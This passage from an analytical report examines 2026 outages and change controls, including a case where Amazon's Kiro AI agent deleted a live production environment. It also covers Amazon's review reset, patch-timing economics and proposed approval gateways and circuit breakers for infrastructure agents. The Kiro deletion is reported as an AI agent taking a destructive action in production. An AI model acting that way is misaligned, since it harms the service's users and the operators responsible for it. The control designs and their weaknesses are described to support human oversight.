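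The two accounts are mostly compatible. Kiro's permissions allowed it to delete the environment, and Kiro chose to do so. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same, but few engineers would begin work on a live service by deleting its environment. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of production changes and the number of mistakes, both with and without an agent.

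A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". The second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, another AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but had also said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements can be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

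Outsiders can't settle much of this because AWS has published no step-by-step account like the one for DynamoDB. It promises a public summary only when an outage has broad and significant effects on customers, and an outage of one cost-reporting service in one region evidently doesn't qualify. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company, describes Kiro's action as a "teardown-and-replace" in CloudFormation, a tool that builds a whole environment from a written description. If that is correct, a log might have shown the deletion as one routine operation.

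AWS afterwards introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder questions whether these measures fit Amazon's claim that the cause was simply user error. That objection is weak, since peer review is a reasonable precaution against human error too. How much protection it gives depends on what the peer reviews. If a colleague approves only an engineer's access, the engineer's agent can still delete an environment without further review. To prevent that, the colleague would have to approve the deletion itself.

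Kiro's own authorisation prompt is no substitute for review by a second person, because the person who answers it is the one who gave the agent the job. Citigroup's trader was in the same position when he or she dismissed warnings about his or her own order.

### The retail outages of March 2026

The next outages affected many more people. Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours kept them from checking out or seeing their accounts or product prices.

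NDTV's *Amazon Announces 90-Day Code Safety Reset Amid AI-Related Outages* repeats figures that Business Insider obtained from internal documents. The incident of 2 March caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI tool Q was one of the triggers. In the outage of 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, more than 50 times as many. That outage followed a change that someone had put into production without the formal documentation and approval process, and NDTV doesn't mention an AI tool as a factor. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* places the symptoms of both events on 2 March, so readers could easily blame Q for the larger loss.

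Amazon discussed the incidents at a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 and listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

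Amazon disputes much of this in a statement about the retail outages. It says the incidents were unrelated and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

| Point in dispute | Press and monitoring reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the incidents | A factor in a trend, according to the Financial Times | One incident involved an AI tool |
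| Kind of AI involvement | "Gen-AI assisted changes" | Bad advice, but no AI-written code |
| Senior approval for AI-assisted changes | Now compulsory for junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder | No such rule |
| Lost orders | 120,000 on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March, according to NDTV | No figure in its statement |

Some of the disagreement is about wording, since an engineer who writes code on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. But Amazon also says the incident's cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the bad advice. Amazon blames systems that let one team's mistake have a broader effect than it should have. That matches the "high blast radius" in the briefing note, so Amazon and its critics agree on this point.

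OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary attributes severe outages in both the online store and AWS to AI-assisted code, but Amazon denies that AWS was involved in the March incidents. A count of AI-related outages based on such a database would therefore rely on a disputed account.

The number of lost orders is also uncertain. It is probably an estimate based on how many orders Amazon expected in those hours, and some customers must have bought the same things later.

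### What the reset required

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping service. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. For each change to one of these, engineers had to:

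- get two people to review it,
- record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and
- use an automated system that applies Amazon's central rules for reliability.

Treadwell called these practices temporary and said Amazon would meanwhile develop "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning checks based on fixed rules and checks by AI agents.

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that senior engineers do not have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which contradicts Wharton's account of the new reviews. Amazon's denial is consistent with the reset if the two-reviewer rule covered every change to a critical system, no matter who or what wrote it. Such a rule is also easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted work alone, because reviewers can't always tell whether an engineer asked an AI tool for advice. The narrower rule could have missed the change of 5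 March.

The reset was an approval gate with automated checks. It was not a change-rate limit, since engineers could make as many changes as reviewers would approve. It was also not a synchronisation checkpoint, because work on the 335 systems apparently continued. The meeting on 10 March covered only a few past failures.

Amazon hasn't disclosed how many changes the rule covered, but the second review could take up a lot of engineers' time. Suppose engineers made five changes a day to each system, or 1,675 in all, and each second review took 20 minutes. The reviews would take about 558 hours a day, the full working time of 70 engineers, not counting any delay to the changes. DORA's surveys linked heavy approval to slower releases, and reviewers who have too much to read tend to skim. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. It denies that the cuts contributed to outages,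 but PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* quotes a long-serving employee who calls the workload "untenable".

A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses half of all faults, together they miss a quarter, but a second reviewer who consults the same outdated wiki as the first will catch little that the first missed. Amazon's update to its internal guidance may have done more to prevent a repeat of that incident than another approval would.

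When the 90-day reset ends, its temporary safeguards expire and Amazon's systems are less protected, whereas a safeguard comes back when one of Google's overrides expires. A fixed end date is reasonable if better checks are ready by then. Otherwise, Amazon would do better to end the reset when those checks pass a test.

### Which control would have stopped each event

Suppose each of these systems had a limit of 20 changes an hour. It would have done little in most of the cases.

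| Event | Effect of 20 changes an hour | More promising control |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's empty DNS entry | None, because one deletion emptied it | Software refuses to delete a plan in use or the last address |
| Load-balancer failover | Some, if each removal counted as a change | A floor on the capacity left in service |
| Cost Explorer | None, if Kiro deleted the environment in one operation | A second person approves deletions in production |
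| Wrong delivery times, 2 March | Little, if one change reached every customer | Progressive rollout, and correct documentation |
| Checkout outage, 5 March | Little, for the same reason | Production accepts changes only through the approved route |

The entries for March are the least certain, because Amazon hasn't published the technical details. If the change of 5 March reached every customer at once, a progressive rollout could have limited the damage even though the engineer had skipped the approval process. A second reviewer could not have helped unless the engineer had submitted the change. Software has to enforce the route that changes take to production, as Google's safe proxies do by blocking direct connections.

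The controls for DynamoDB and Cost Explorer depend on what a change would do, not on how many changes came before it. Hall (2026) argues for this approach in *AI code quality*. He writes that adding "three more approvers" lengthens the queue without making anyone better informed. He would require separate authorisation and a recovery rehearsal for deployments that alter stored data. He would also deny agents permissions they don't need. For example, an agent that drafts a database change doesn't need to be able to destroy live data. In a 2025 case he cites, an agent from the software company Replit deleted data from a customer's application database. Replit restored the data and began to separate development databases from production by default.

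For Cost Explorer, a consequence-based gate might have three rules:

1. The agent may delete and rebuild any environment that the company has marked as a test copy.
2. In production, it may delete one of several identical servers if enough of the others are healthy.
3. It must wait for a second person before it deletes anything in production that has no working replacement.

Kiro's plan would have fallen under the third rule. The reviewer would have had one unusual request to consider, which people seem to handle better than the fiftieth routine one. The rules fail if somebody labels a production environment as a test copy, a mistake similar to the misconfigured role that Amazon blames. A record of which environments received customer requests in the past week would be a useful second check on the label.

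A person couldn't have approved the DynamoDB deletion in the same way, because the Enactors replace plans all the time and a reviewer would see thousands of harmless clean-ups for each dangerous one. Software would have to judge the consequence instead, which it could easily do by counting the addresses left in the DNS entry.

A count-based limit is still useful for the load balancers, where automation caused damage by repeated removals. It also doesn't require anyone to predict which consequence matters. Before October, AWS's engineers evidently hadn't foreseen that the clean-up could delete the plan in use.

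### After the 90 days

If the reset began on the day of the meeting, it ran until about 8 June 2026. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced whether it then kept, relaxed or replaced the rules. It has also published no data on outcomes, such as the number of severe incidents on the 335 systems or how long changes waited for approval, so it is unknown whether the reset worked.

Even a sharp fall in incidents would be hard to interpret. Suppose Amazon's retail site averages one severe incident a week, occurring at random. Four or more would then occur in about 1.9% of weeks, or roughly once a year, and the following week would have one on average even if the company changed nothing. A reset introduced right after the worst week of the year would therefore nearly always seem to work. Amazon could learn more by comparing incidents per change on the 335 systems with the rate on systems that kept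 the old rules, over several months.

Meanwhile, Amazon's engineers were promoting faster releases. McLaren Stanley, who works on its mobile shopping apps, described pilot projects in which teams put an average of 4.5 times as many releases into production, according to InfoCom's *McLaren Stanley (Amazon): Η AI δεν αντικαθιστά τους προγραμματιστές* (2026). AI Engineer, a developer conference organiser, gives 4.5 times as the median improvement in its account of a talk by Clare Liguori of AWS. Engineers in those pilots wrote perhaps 1–2% of the code themselves and rarely intervened.

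Neither account gives a change failure rate. With 4.5 times as many releases, that rate would have to fall by 78% to keep the number of failures from rising. The account of Liguori's talk describes easily reversed decisions as a chance to move faster, which would fit well with stricter review for changes such as Kiro's deletion.

On 27 October Amazon published new guidelines for its software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) tells them to judge their work by long-term results for customers and the business. Terkowitz calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", but says they still correlate well with the results that matter. A week later, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that AWS's Velocity Labs team had taken an AI model from concept to public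 release in less than a week.

These guidelines cover how managers assess engineers, so they don't replace the reset's rules on who must approve a change, but they could affect how many unnecessary changes agents make. In May, employees had reportedly used an internal agent called MeshClaw to raise their AI usage scores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. MeshClaw can deploy code, so using it needlessly could lead to unnecessary changes to production, though there is no report that this happened.

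Terkowitz's memo discourages the practice and accepts that some work doesn't benefit from AI. But as Neely (2026) points out in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, the memo also recommends looking at the tenth of teams that use AI least, and warns that people who don't adopt AI are falling behind. An engineer who decides that an agent shouldn't touch a critical system may still worry about how that decision will look in the usage figures.

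## The outages of November 2026 and the cost of waiting

Amazon's reset slowed work that could probably wait, such as new features for a shopping site. A security patch is harder to postpone, because attackers may use the flaw in the meantime. Within a week in November 2026, Microsoft, the US air traffic system, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. Some officials blamed the outages on hurried patches for flaws that AI had found, but that explanation fits only some of them.

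| Date | What failed | Cause, according to the organisation | Link to patches for AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A defect from July, exposed by a shift in traffic | None known |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications | A bad router installation | None known |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's transactions | A software bug | A senator's office says so, but the bank hasn't confirmed it |
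| 17 November | The NSA's classified network | Trouble during scheduled maintenance | The same office says so, but the NSA hasn't publicly confirmed it |

### Microsoft's July defect

Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services sit behind a gateway, a layer of servers that receives users' connections and passes them on. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, who traced the defect to a fix for these servers. Microsoft began installing the fix in July, extended it worldwide over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months. The defect was worst on newer machines with many processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests had mostly used less powerful ones.

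Early on 12 November, Microsoft's software moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that also carried email, a routine response to a disruption. About 14% of that gateway's servers were already out of service. When US traffic peaked about 15 hours later, servers began to freeze. The software sent their connections to the remaining servers, which then froze too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in under two hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which summarises the company's full incident report, gives that figure for North America only. A separate fault kept the usual safeguards from containing the failure.

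Recovery was slow, partly because Microsoft's normal rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the repair, restart it again and put it back. Some returning servers froze again under the waiting traffic, so Microsoft restored them in groups. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft apologizes for nationwide outage, but what took so long?*, Microsoft accepted the slower pace because it made the restoration more stable. Email was down for almost 24 hours. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages and ruled out both a cyberattack and AI tools as the cause.

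The fix had gone through a progressive rollout, but the combination of traffic and missing capacity that exposed the defect didn't arise until November. No practical rate limit would have kept the defect off most servers until then. Microsoft instead plans smaller failure zones, separate pools of gateway capacity and a different way of redistributing traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). These changes would limit the damage from defects, including those nobody has found yet.

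### The router in Arkansas

On the following afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for nearly five hours. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress this explanation on 1 December. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's telecommunications network, had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. A technician returned on 13 November and had trouble configuring the router but went ahead anyway, unaware of a defect in the main fibre line. Too much traffic then entered the network through a backup copper line.

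Older equipment elsewhere received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable. The disruption reached 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres. Some radio and radar kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, but airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network, so there was no independent route.

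Responsibility is still in dispute. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, said on 1 December that it had received no such request. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of the contractor and an audit of the FAA's own oversight. The FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic three days before the failure, but Bedford said there was no evidence of any AI-related problem, according to *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026).

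Duffy said L3Harris had done this kind of work thousands of times, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. A novelty test based only on the type of action would therefore have let the job through. The failed attempt in October was a sign that this site was different. An infrastructure agent should treat a failed routine change as a reason for review before it tries again. There had also been a warning in 2009, when a technician misconfigured a router during a similar move to fibre and disrupted 129 air traffic facilities, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Ground Stop*.

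The FAA also plans to reconsider what time of day it does this work. Remote sites have typically had maintenance during the day, while major facilities have it at night. Google Cloud starts rollouts only during working hours, but in air traffic control a fault during those hours strands the most passengers. After the ground stop, the FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 similar routers and suspended further installations. This is close to a synchronisation checkpoint for one type of change, provided work resumes only once investigators understand the cause.

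### What the banks and the NSA have confirmed

JPMorgan Chase blamed its outage on a software bug in its on-premises hardware. An FBI official traced it to a software release the bank had rolled out earlier that day, according to a Fox Business report cited in Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Neither account identifies the release as a security patch.

That claim comes from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that badly implemented patches had a part in the NSA outage and "the banking outages". Forlini lists JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. But Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* reports that, according to JPMorgan, other banks slowed down only in transactions with it. The other banks described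 their own systems as normal or not directly affected. There may have been only one bank outage, which customers noticed at several banks.

The NSA's internal network was down for more than eight hours, according to The Daily Beast's *Stumped CNN Host Sounds Alarm on Mystery Outage Hell*. The agency called this a temporary degradation during "scheduled routine maintenance". Maintenance can include patching, so the statement doesn't contradict Warner's office, although emergency repairs aren't usually described as "scheduled".

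Another report supports the patching explanation. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun article in which three unnamed people said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately given Congress this explanation. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the Sun's report. Warner's staff may have learned of the cause from the same conversations, in which case the two reports are not independent.

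The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee on 18 November that there was so far no indication the outages were related. He and Warner's office could both be right, since two organisations can each install a bad patch in the same week without either outage causing the other. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) goes further and cites experts who link patching to the disruptions in work, banking and travel. The published causes don't support this for Microsoft or the FAA. Microsoft's defect began with a "fix", but the company hasn't described that fix as a security patch, and it had been in place since the summer.

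Thompson (2026), in *Warner on recent tech outages*, reports that Senator Mark Warner said there was no evidence of an AI-generated attack. Walsh (2026), in *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are*, reports that Warner is due to become the committee's chairman and wants a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities. Such a law wouldn't necessarily reveal what JPMorgan installed on 16 November. Requiring companies to publish the change behind a major outage, as AWS did for DynamoDB, would be more useful for judging limits on the speed of changes.

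### More flaws than staff can test

Even if patches caused none of these outages, the number of patches is a problem for anyone who limits changes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. October is a fairer comparison, because November 2025 was a "rather light" month with just over 60 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2025). Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, eight times the roughly 170 it fixed in October 2025. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic.

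Many of these fixes arrive together, which brings back the problem of large releases. If each fix independently has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking something at a particular company, an update with 170 fixes has a 1.7% chance of breaking something there, and one with 1,400 fixes has a 13% chance. No company uses every Microsoft product, so the number of relevant fixes is smaller, but it has presumably grown as well.

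Testing takes longer too. A company that receives 60 patches a month and tests each for two days has four under test on average, by the queueing rule *L* = *λW*. With 1,200 a month it has 80. If it has the staff to test only 20 at once, it has to test less, wait longer or skip some patches. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, quoted by Vicens and Anand, says that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours and without the full testing cycle. He adds that they change parts that everything else depends on, such as the operating system's kernel.

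Banks have been under pressure both to fix flaws quickly and to avoid outages. In April, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs to make sure they were preparing for attacks with models like Mythos, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports. In November, Treasury officials and a banking regulator called banks within minutes of JPMorgan's outage, according to one of Vicens and Anand's unnamed sources. At a later House hearing, the Fed's vice chair for supervision said the Fed was working closely with banks on how they use AI to "identify and patch" flaws, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. A week before that hearing, part of the Treasury had taken systems offline after an intruder got in.

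The people Forlini interviewed explain the situation in two ways. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, calls it a failure of implementation. An AI tool finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. If he is right, companies need better maps of how their systems depend on each other, and adding approvers won't help. Shah and several others who hold this view may be right, but they sell technology to the companies concerned.

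Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considers the disruption a necessary phase. He expects the number of flaws discovered to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems, and compares patching to closing a bridge to mend a crack. The comparison fits the purpose of patching, but a road authority chooses when to close the bridge and warns drivers. His forecast also assumes that companies remove flaws faster than they write new ones, while AI tools are helping programmers produce much more code. Two months of Microsoft's counts are too little data to tell whether the peak has passed. Even if the disruption is necessary, companies could still be handling it badly.

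### How long to test a patch

How long a patch can wait depends on how soon attackers exploit the flaw, and there is little good public data on this. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* states that Mythos shortens the time from discovery to exploit, but it gives no figure, and the statement is from a summary that an AI wrote and editors reviewed. In one case, attackers had been exploiting a flaw in a Fortinet firewall product since early October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025), but the US cybersecurity agency CISA did not require federal agencies to install the fix until 21 November.

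There is better data on how many flaws attackers ever use. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November and knew of attacks on 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. The true share is higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers will exploit some of the flaws later.

A small model shows how these risks affect the best time to install a patch. It is an illustration with invented values. Suppose a company tests a patch for *t* days before installing it everywhere. Its total expected loss is

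*h* × *B* × *t* + *F* × *p* × e^(−*kt*),

where *h* is the daily chance that attackers exploit the flaw against the company, *B* is the loss from a breach, *F* is the loss from an outage if the patch fails, *p* is the chance of failure without any testing, and *k* is how quickly testing lowers that chance. The *h* × *B* × *t* part grows with every day of waiting, and the other part shrinks.

One more day of testing adds *h* × *B* to the expected loss from a breach. It also reduces the expected loss from an outage, at a rate of *k* × *F* × *p* × e^(−*kt*) per day. The company should stop testing when the two are equal, which gives

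*t* = ln(*kFp* / *hB*) / *k*.

If *hB* is at least *kFp*, the best delay is zero. Suppose *p* is 5% and *k* is 0.5, so each day of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk. Suppose also that a breach causes five times the loss of an outage (*F* = 1, *B* = 5). The table gives expected losses as a percentage of the loss from one outage.

| Daily chance of exploitation | Best delay | Loss with no delay | Loss with the best delay | Loss after a week |
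|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.6 days | 5.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.2% | 1.8 days | 5.0% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.5% | None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 17.7% |
| 2% | None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 70.2% |

A fixed one-week wait is nearly ideal for the least dangerous flaws and much too long for the most dangerous ones. (The week-long cooldown for new software packages is different because it guards against malicious releases.) If attacks on VulnCheck's 1.4% of flaws were spread evenly over the 30 days after disclosure, the average flaw would have about a 0.05% chance each day of being attacked somewhere, and a smaller chance at any one company. Most patches could therefore wait a few days. A flaw that attackers are already using belongs in the bottom rows of the table.

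It is doubtful that *h* is constant, because attackers can study a flaw once it is public, so the risk may jump on the day the patch comes out. That would favour shorter delays for serious flaws. The values of *B* and *F* also depend on whose losses the company counts. JPMorgan's outage inconvenienced other banks' customers, and a bank that ignores those customers will test too little, although a breach can also harm outsiders.

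The model also assumes that enough testing will find any fault, which wasn't true at Microsoft. An additional chance *q* of a fault that the tests can't reveal adds *F* × *q* to the expected loss however long the company waits, so the best delay stays the same. Microsoft's outage is therefore a reason to test on different hardware and to limit the blast radius, but not to run the same tests for longer.

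### Room for urgent repairs

A single cap on all changes works badly when patches arrive faster than the cap allows. If 40 patches arrive each day and the operator allows 20 changes a day, 600 known flaws remain open after a month. At the year's rate of exploitation, attackers would use about eight of those 600, and about 16 of the full 1,200. An operator who could recognise those 16 could easily patch them within the cap.

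Nobody can predict perfectly which flaws attackers will use. Even if staff flag ten flaws for every one that attackers eventually use, that makes 160 urgent patches a month, or between five and six a day. A separate allowance of six a day would cover them on average, with some room for bursts. Because the allowance is separate, an agent can't use it up on routine upgrades, and a week of emergencies doesn't stop all other work.

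The ranking matters more than the size of the allowance. Deloitte, the consultancy, advises banks to judge each flaw in context rather than rely on severity scores, which rate how serious a flaw could be in theory. A severe flaw in a program that no outsider can reach may be less urgent than a moderate one in a public login page. A listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is a reliable reason to hurry, but CISA lists a flaw only after someone has been attacked through it. Ranking is less useful when a supplier puts hundreds of fixes into one update, because the operator can choose which machines to update first, such as those that face the internet, but not which fixes to install.

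A progressive rollout can replace much of the waiting. In the example with a daily exploitation chance of 0.2%, suppose the company starts at once, takes a day to reach every server, and can stop early enough to cut the loss from a bad patch to a fifth of the loss from a full outage. The expected outage loss is then 1%. A day of exposure adds another 1%, even if the company stays fully exposed until it has patched the last server. The total is 2%, compared with 3.8% for testing first and then installing the patch everywhere. This works only if the updated part can fail without affecting the rest. The release at JPMorgan reportedly affected only a subset of its systems, yet it delayed transactions across the country.

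Temporary protections make waiting safer by lowering *h*, the daily chance of exploitation. An operator might block outside access to the vulnerable feature or switch the feature off, as the FAA did with its routers for a different reason. If that reduces *h* from 0.5% to 0.05%, the best delay rises from zero to 4.6 days and the expected loss falls from 5.0% to 1.7%, not counting any loss from doing without the feature. The protection is also a change that can break something. It should have an expiry date, like Google's overrides, so that nobody mistakes it for a permanent repair.

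Any fast route tends to attract ordinary work, as the FCA's figures on emergency changes suggested. An operator can make that harder with a few rules:

- Software outside the agent's control checks for a stated reason, such as known attacks on the flaw or a vulnerable service that outsiders can reach.
- The urgent route shortens testing and skips the queue, but keeps the progressive rollout and the health checks.
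- Staff review every use within a few days, including whether the patch was really urgent.
- If the share of urgent patches rises well above what the operator planned for (13% in the example), people examine the criteria before raising the allowance.

The share can also rise without abuse, either because attackers have become faster or because the ordinary limit is too low for staff to do necessary work within it. In the second case, the operator should raise the ordinary limit so that those patches get full testing.

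## Designs proposed for AI agents in 2026

An allowance for urgent patches has to work alongside approvals, stops for review and limits on ordinary changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an October 2026 paper by Podala Narasimha, combines most of these controls in one architecture for agents that run Kubernetes clusters. Two other 2026 designs focus on what reviewers see and how to introduce the rules. None of the three papers reports results from a production system.

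### Tiers, budgets and approval of one exact call

In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent can't change the cluster directly. It sends each request to a gateway, a program that checks the request against the operator's rules and then forwards, holds or refuses it. The rules depend on the type of action and on where it would take place. (Staging is a rehearsal copy of production.)

| The agent wants to | Development | Staging | Production |
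|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs or settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person must accept the proposal |
| Make a change | Automatic | Goes ahead, and staff receive a notice | A person approves it first |
| Delete something | A person approves it first | A person approves it first | Refused |

An agent that can't delete a program in production can still propose the deletion in a pull request. The person who reviews the request is the last safeguard, because once they accept it, other software deletes the program and keeps a history of the change.

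Each agent and each session also has a limit on changes per time window, along with limits on tool calls, model use and spending. Another limit covers how often agents may change the same object. The paper gives no numbers for these limits. The main limits apply to each agent separately, so they don't cap the total for all agents.

A circuit breaker stops the agent and hands the incident to a person when several repairs of the same object have failed, the gateway has refused several requests, or a change hasn't improved the measurement that triggered the alarm. For example, if an agent restarts a program when the real problem is the database behind it, the errors continue, so the breaker stops the agent and an engineer takes over.

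The breaker wouldn't help if the prod-api memory alert returned every night, because each restart would look like a success. A budget for that program would reveal the pattern only if its window covered several days.

Before approving a production change, an engineer sees who requested it, the agent's reason, the exact command and a preview of the result. The gateway ties the approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool and its settings. If the engineer approves a restart of the checkout service and the agent then asks to restart the payment service, the fingerprints differ and the approval doesn't apply. The approval also expires after a time the operator chooses.

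The fingerprint doesn't stop the agent from repeating the approved command before the approval expires, so an operator should also make each approval valid only once. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the state of the system. If a colleague takes half of the checkout servers out of service just after the approval, the restart is still the approved command, but it may now bring checkout down.

Podala Narasimha acknowledges testing none of this. He or she works through four scenarios in prose, including a runaway series of restarts, and proposes experiments for later. One experiment would count approvals and measure how long they take per incident under each tier, as a sign of approval fatigue. The sample gateway code contains no rule that permits a restart in development, so it would block an action that the table of tiers makes automatic.

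### Approving a change together with its evidence

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) deals with the possibility that a system changes after an action is approved but before it is carried out. In the paper's example, an agent requests to open a firewall port while a service is slow. Software rewrites the request in a standard form, called a contract, that states the target, the change, the conditions that must hold before and after it, and how to reverse it. The software also attaches evidence, such as the measured delays, the current firewall settings and the incident ticket.

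The reviewer approves the contract and that particular evidence together. A separate program called a broker compares the live firewall with the evidence just before the change. If the firewall has since changed too much, the broker does not act.

The approval an agent's action needs depends on a score, which is a weighted sum of blast radius, new privileges, sensitive data, difficulty of reversal, and uncertainty. Restarting a program that keeps no data needs only an automatic policy check. A rollback also needs approval from a group of automated validators, and a firewall change needs both of these plus human signatures. Agents may never delete audit logs.

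He and Yu expect less rubber-stamping because reviewers judge a concrete change instead of reading a long record of the agent's reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not test whether reviewers can tell safe contracts from dangerous ones. The score also covers only one contract at a time, and its formula has no term for earlier changes, even though they warn that a firewall change, a wider role, a rollback and a log export can each seem reasonable but together cause serious harm.

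Emergency changes go through the same system, with narrow, short-lived permissions and a mandatory review afterwards. This preserves the evidence but doesn't help when the approval system itself is down, so Google keeps separate break-glass tools for its networks.

He and Yu built a prototype and ran it on one workstation, where it acted on simulated cloud services. Three engineers labelled 500 contracts with the correct decisions, and the prototype processed the whole set five times, for 2,500 attempts.

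| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe changes admitted | 0.4% |
| Agreement with the engineers on the type of approval needed | 96.8% |
| Fewer human approvals than if people approved everything | 68.2% |
| Median delay for a policy check alone | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Median delay with automated validators | 185 milliseconds |

If the 0.4% refers to all attempts, the prototype admitted ten unsafe changes, which could be the same two contracts in each of the five runs. Repeating the set shows whether the software is consistent, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle new requests. The paper lists seven alternatives, including human approval alone, but gives no unsafe-admission rate for any of them, so it is unclear whether 0.4% is an improvement.

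The delays are negligible compared with the time people need to review requests. If a team received 300 requests a day, a 68.2% reduction would still leave about 95 to approve, more than three times as many as three engineers could review at ten each a day.

### Observing before enforcing

An operator can find out how many reviews a set of rules will create before it holds up any work. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe software that answers each request with "allow", "review" or "deny". A prohibition always outranks a permission, and an unknown action or missing evidence leads to review. They suggest introducing it in four stages:

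1. The software records the agents' actions and blocks nothing.
2. It works out what it would have decided, and people compare those decisions with current practice.
3. It enforces the clearest permissions and prohibitions, while people review the ambiguous cases.
4. It covers more types of action once the team understands the effect on decisions, incidents and reviewers' workload.

For example, if agents make 200 changes a day and the second stage marks 60 for review, but the team can examine only 30, the team can correct the rules or slow the agents down before a queue forms. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend tracking reviewer load, waiting times, needless reviews and the most common reasons for review.

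They haven't tried the four stages in an organisation. The early stages also leave an agent's existing permissions in place, so it could delete a database and the software would only record the deletion. An operator should block deletions from the first day and introduce the other rules gradually.

In tests of its decisions on 60,000 artificial cases, the software chose the right answer 98.9% of the time and never allowed anything it should have stopped. This is weak evidence, because the correct answers came from rules with the same logic as the software. The tests that removed one control at a time are more informative. The software wrongly allowed 12.8% of all cases without the rule for unknown actions, and 28.7% without the evidence requirement. These percentages depend on how often each problem appeared in the artificial cases.

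Another test used 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian regulations, a third of them about corporate IT. Two people judged each one independently, and they allowed 80, sent 20 to review and denied 50. VeriWeave again allowed nothing it should have stopped, but it sent 30 of the 80 harmless cases to review.

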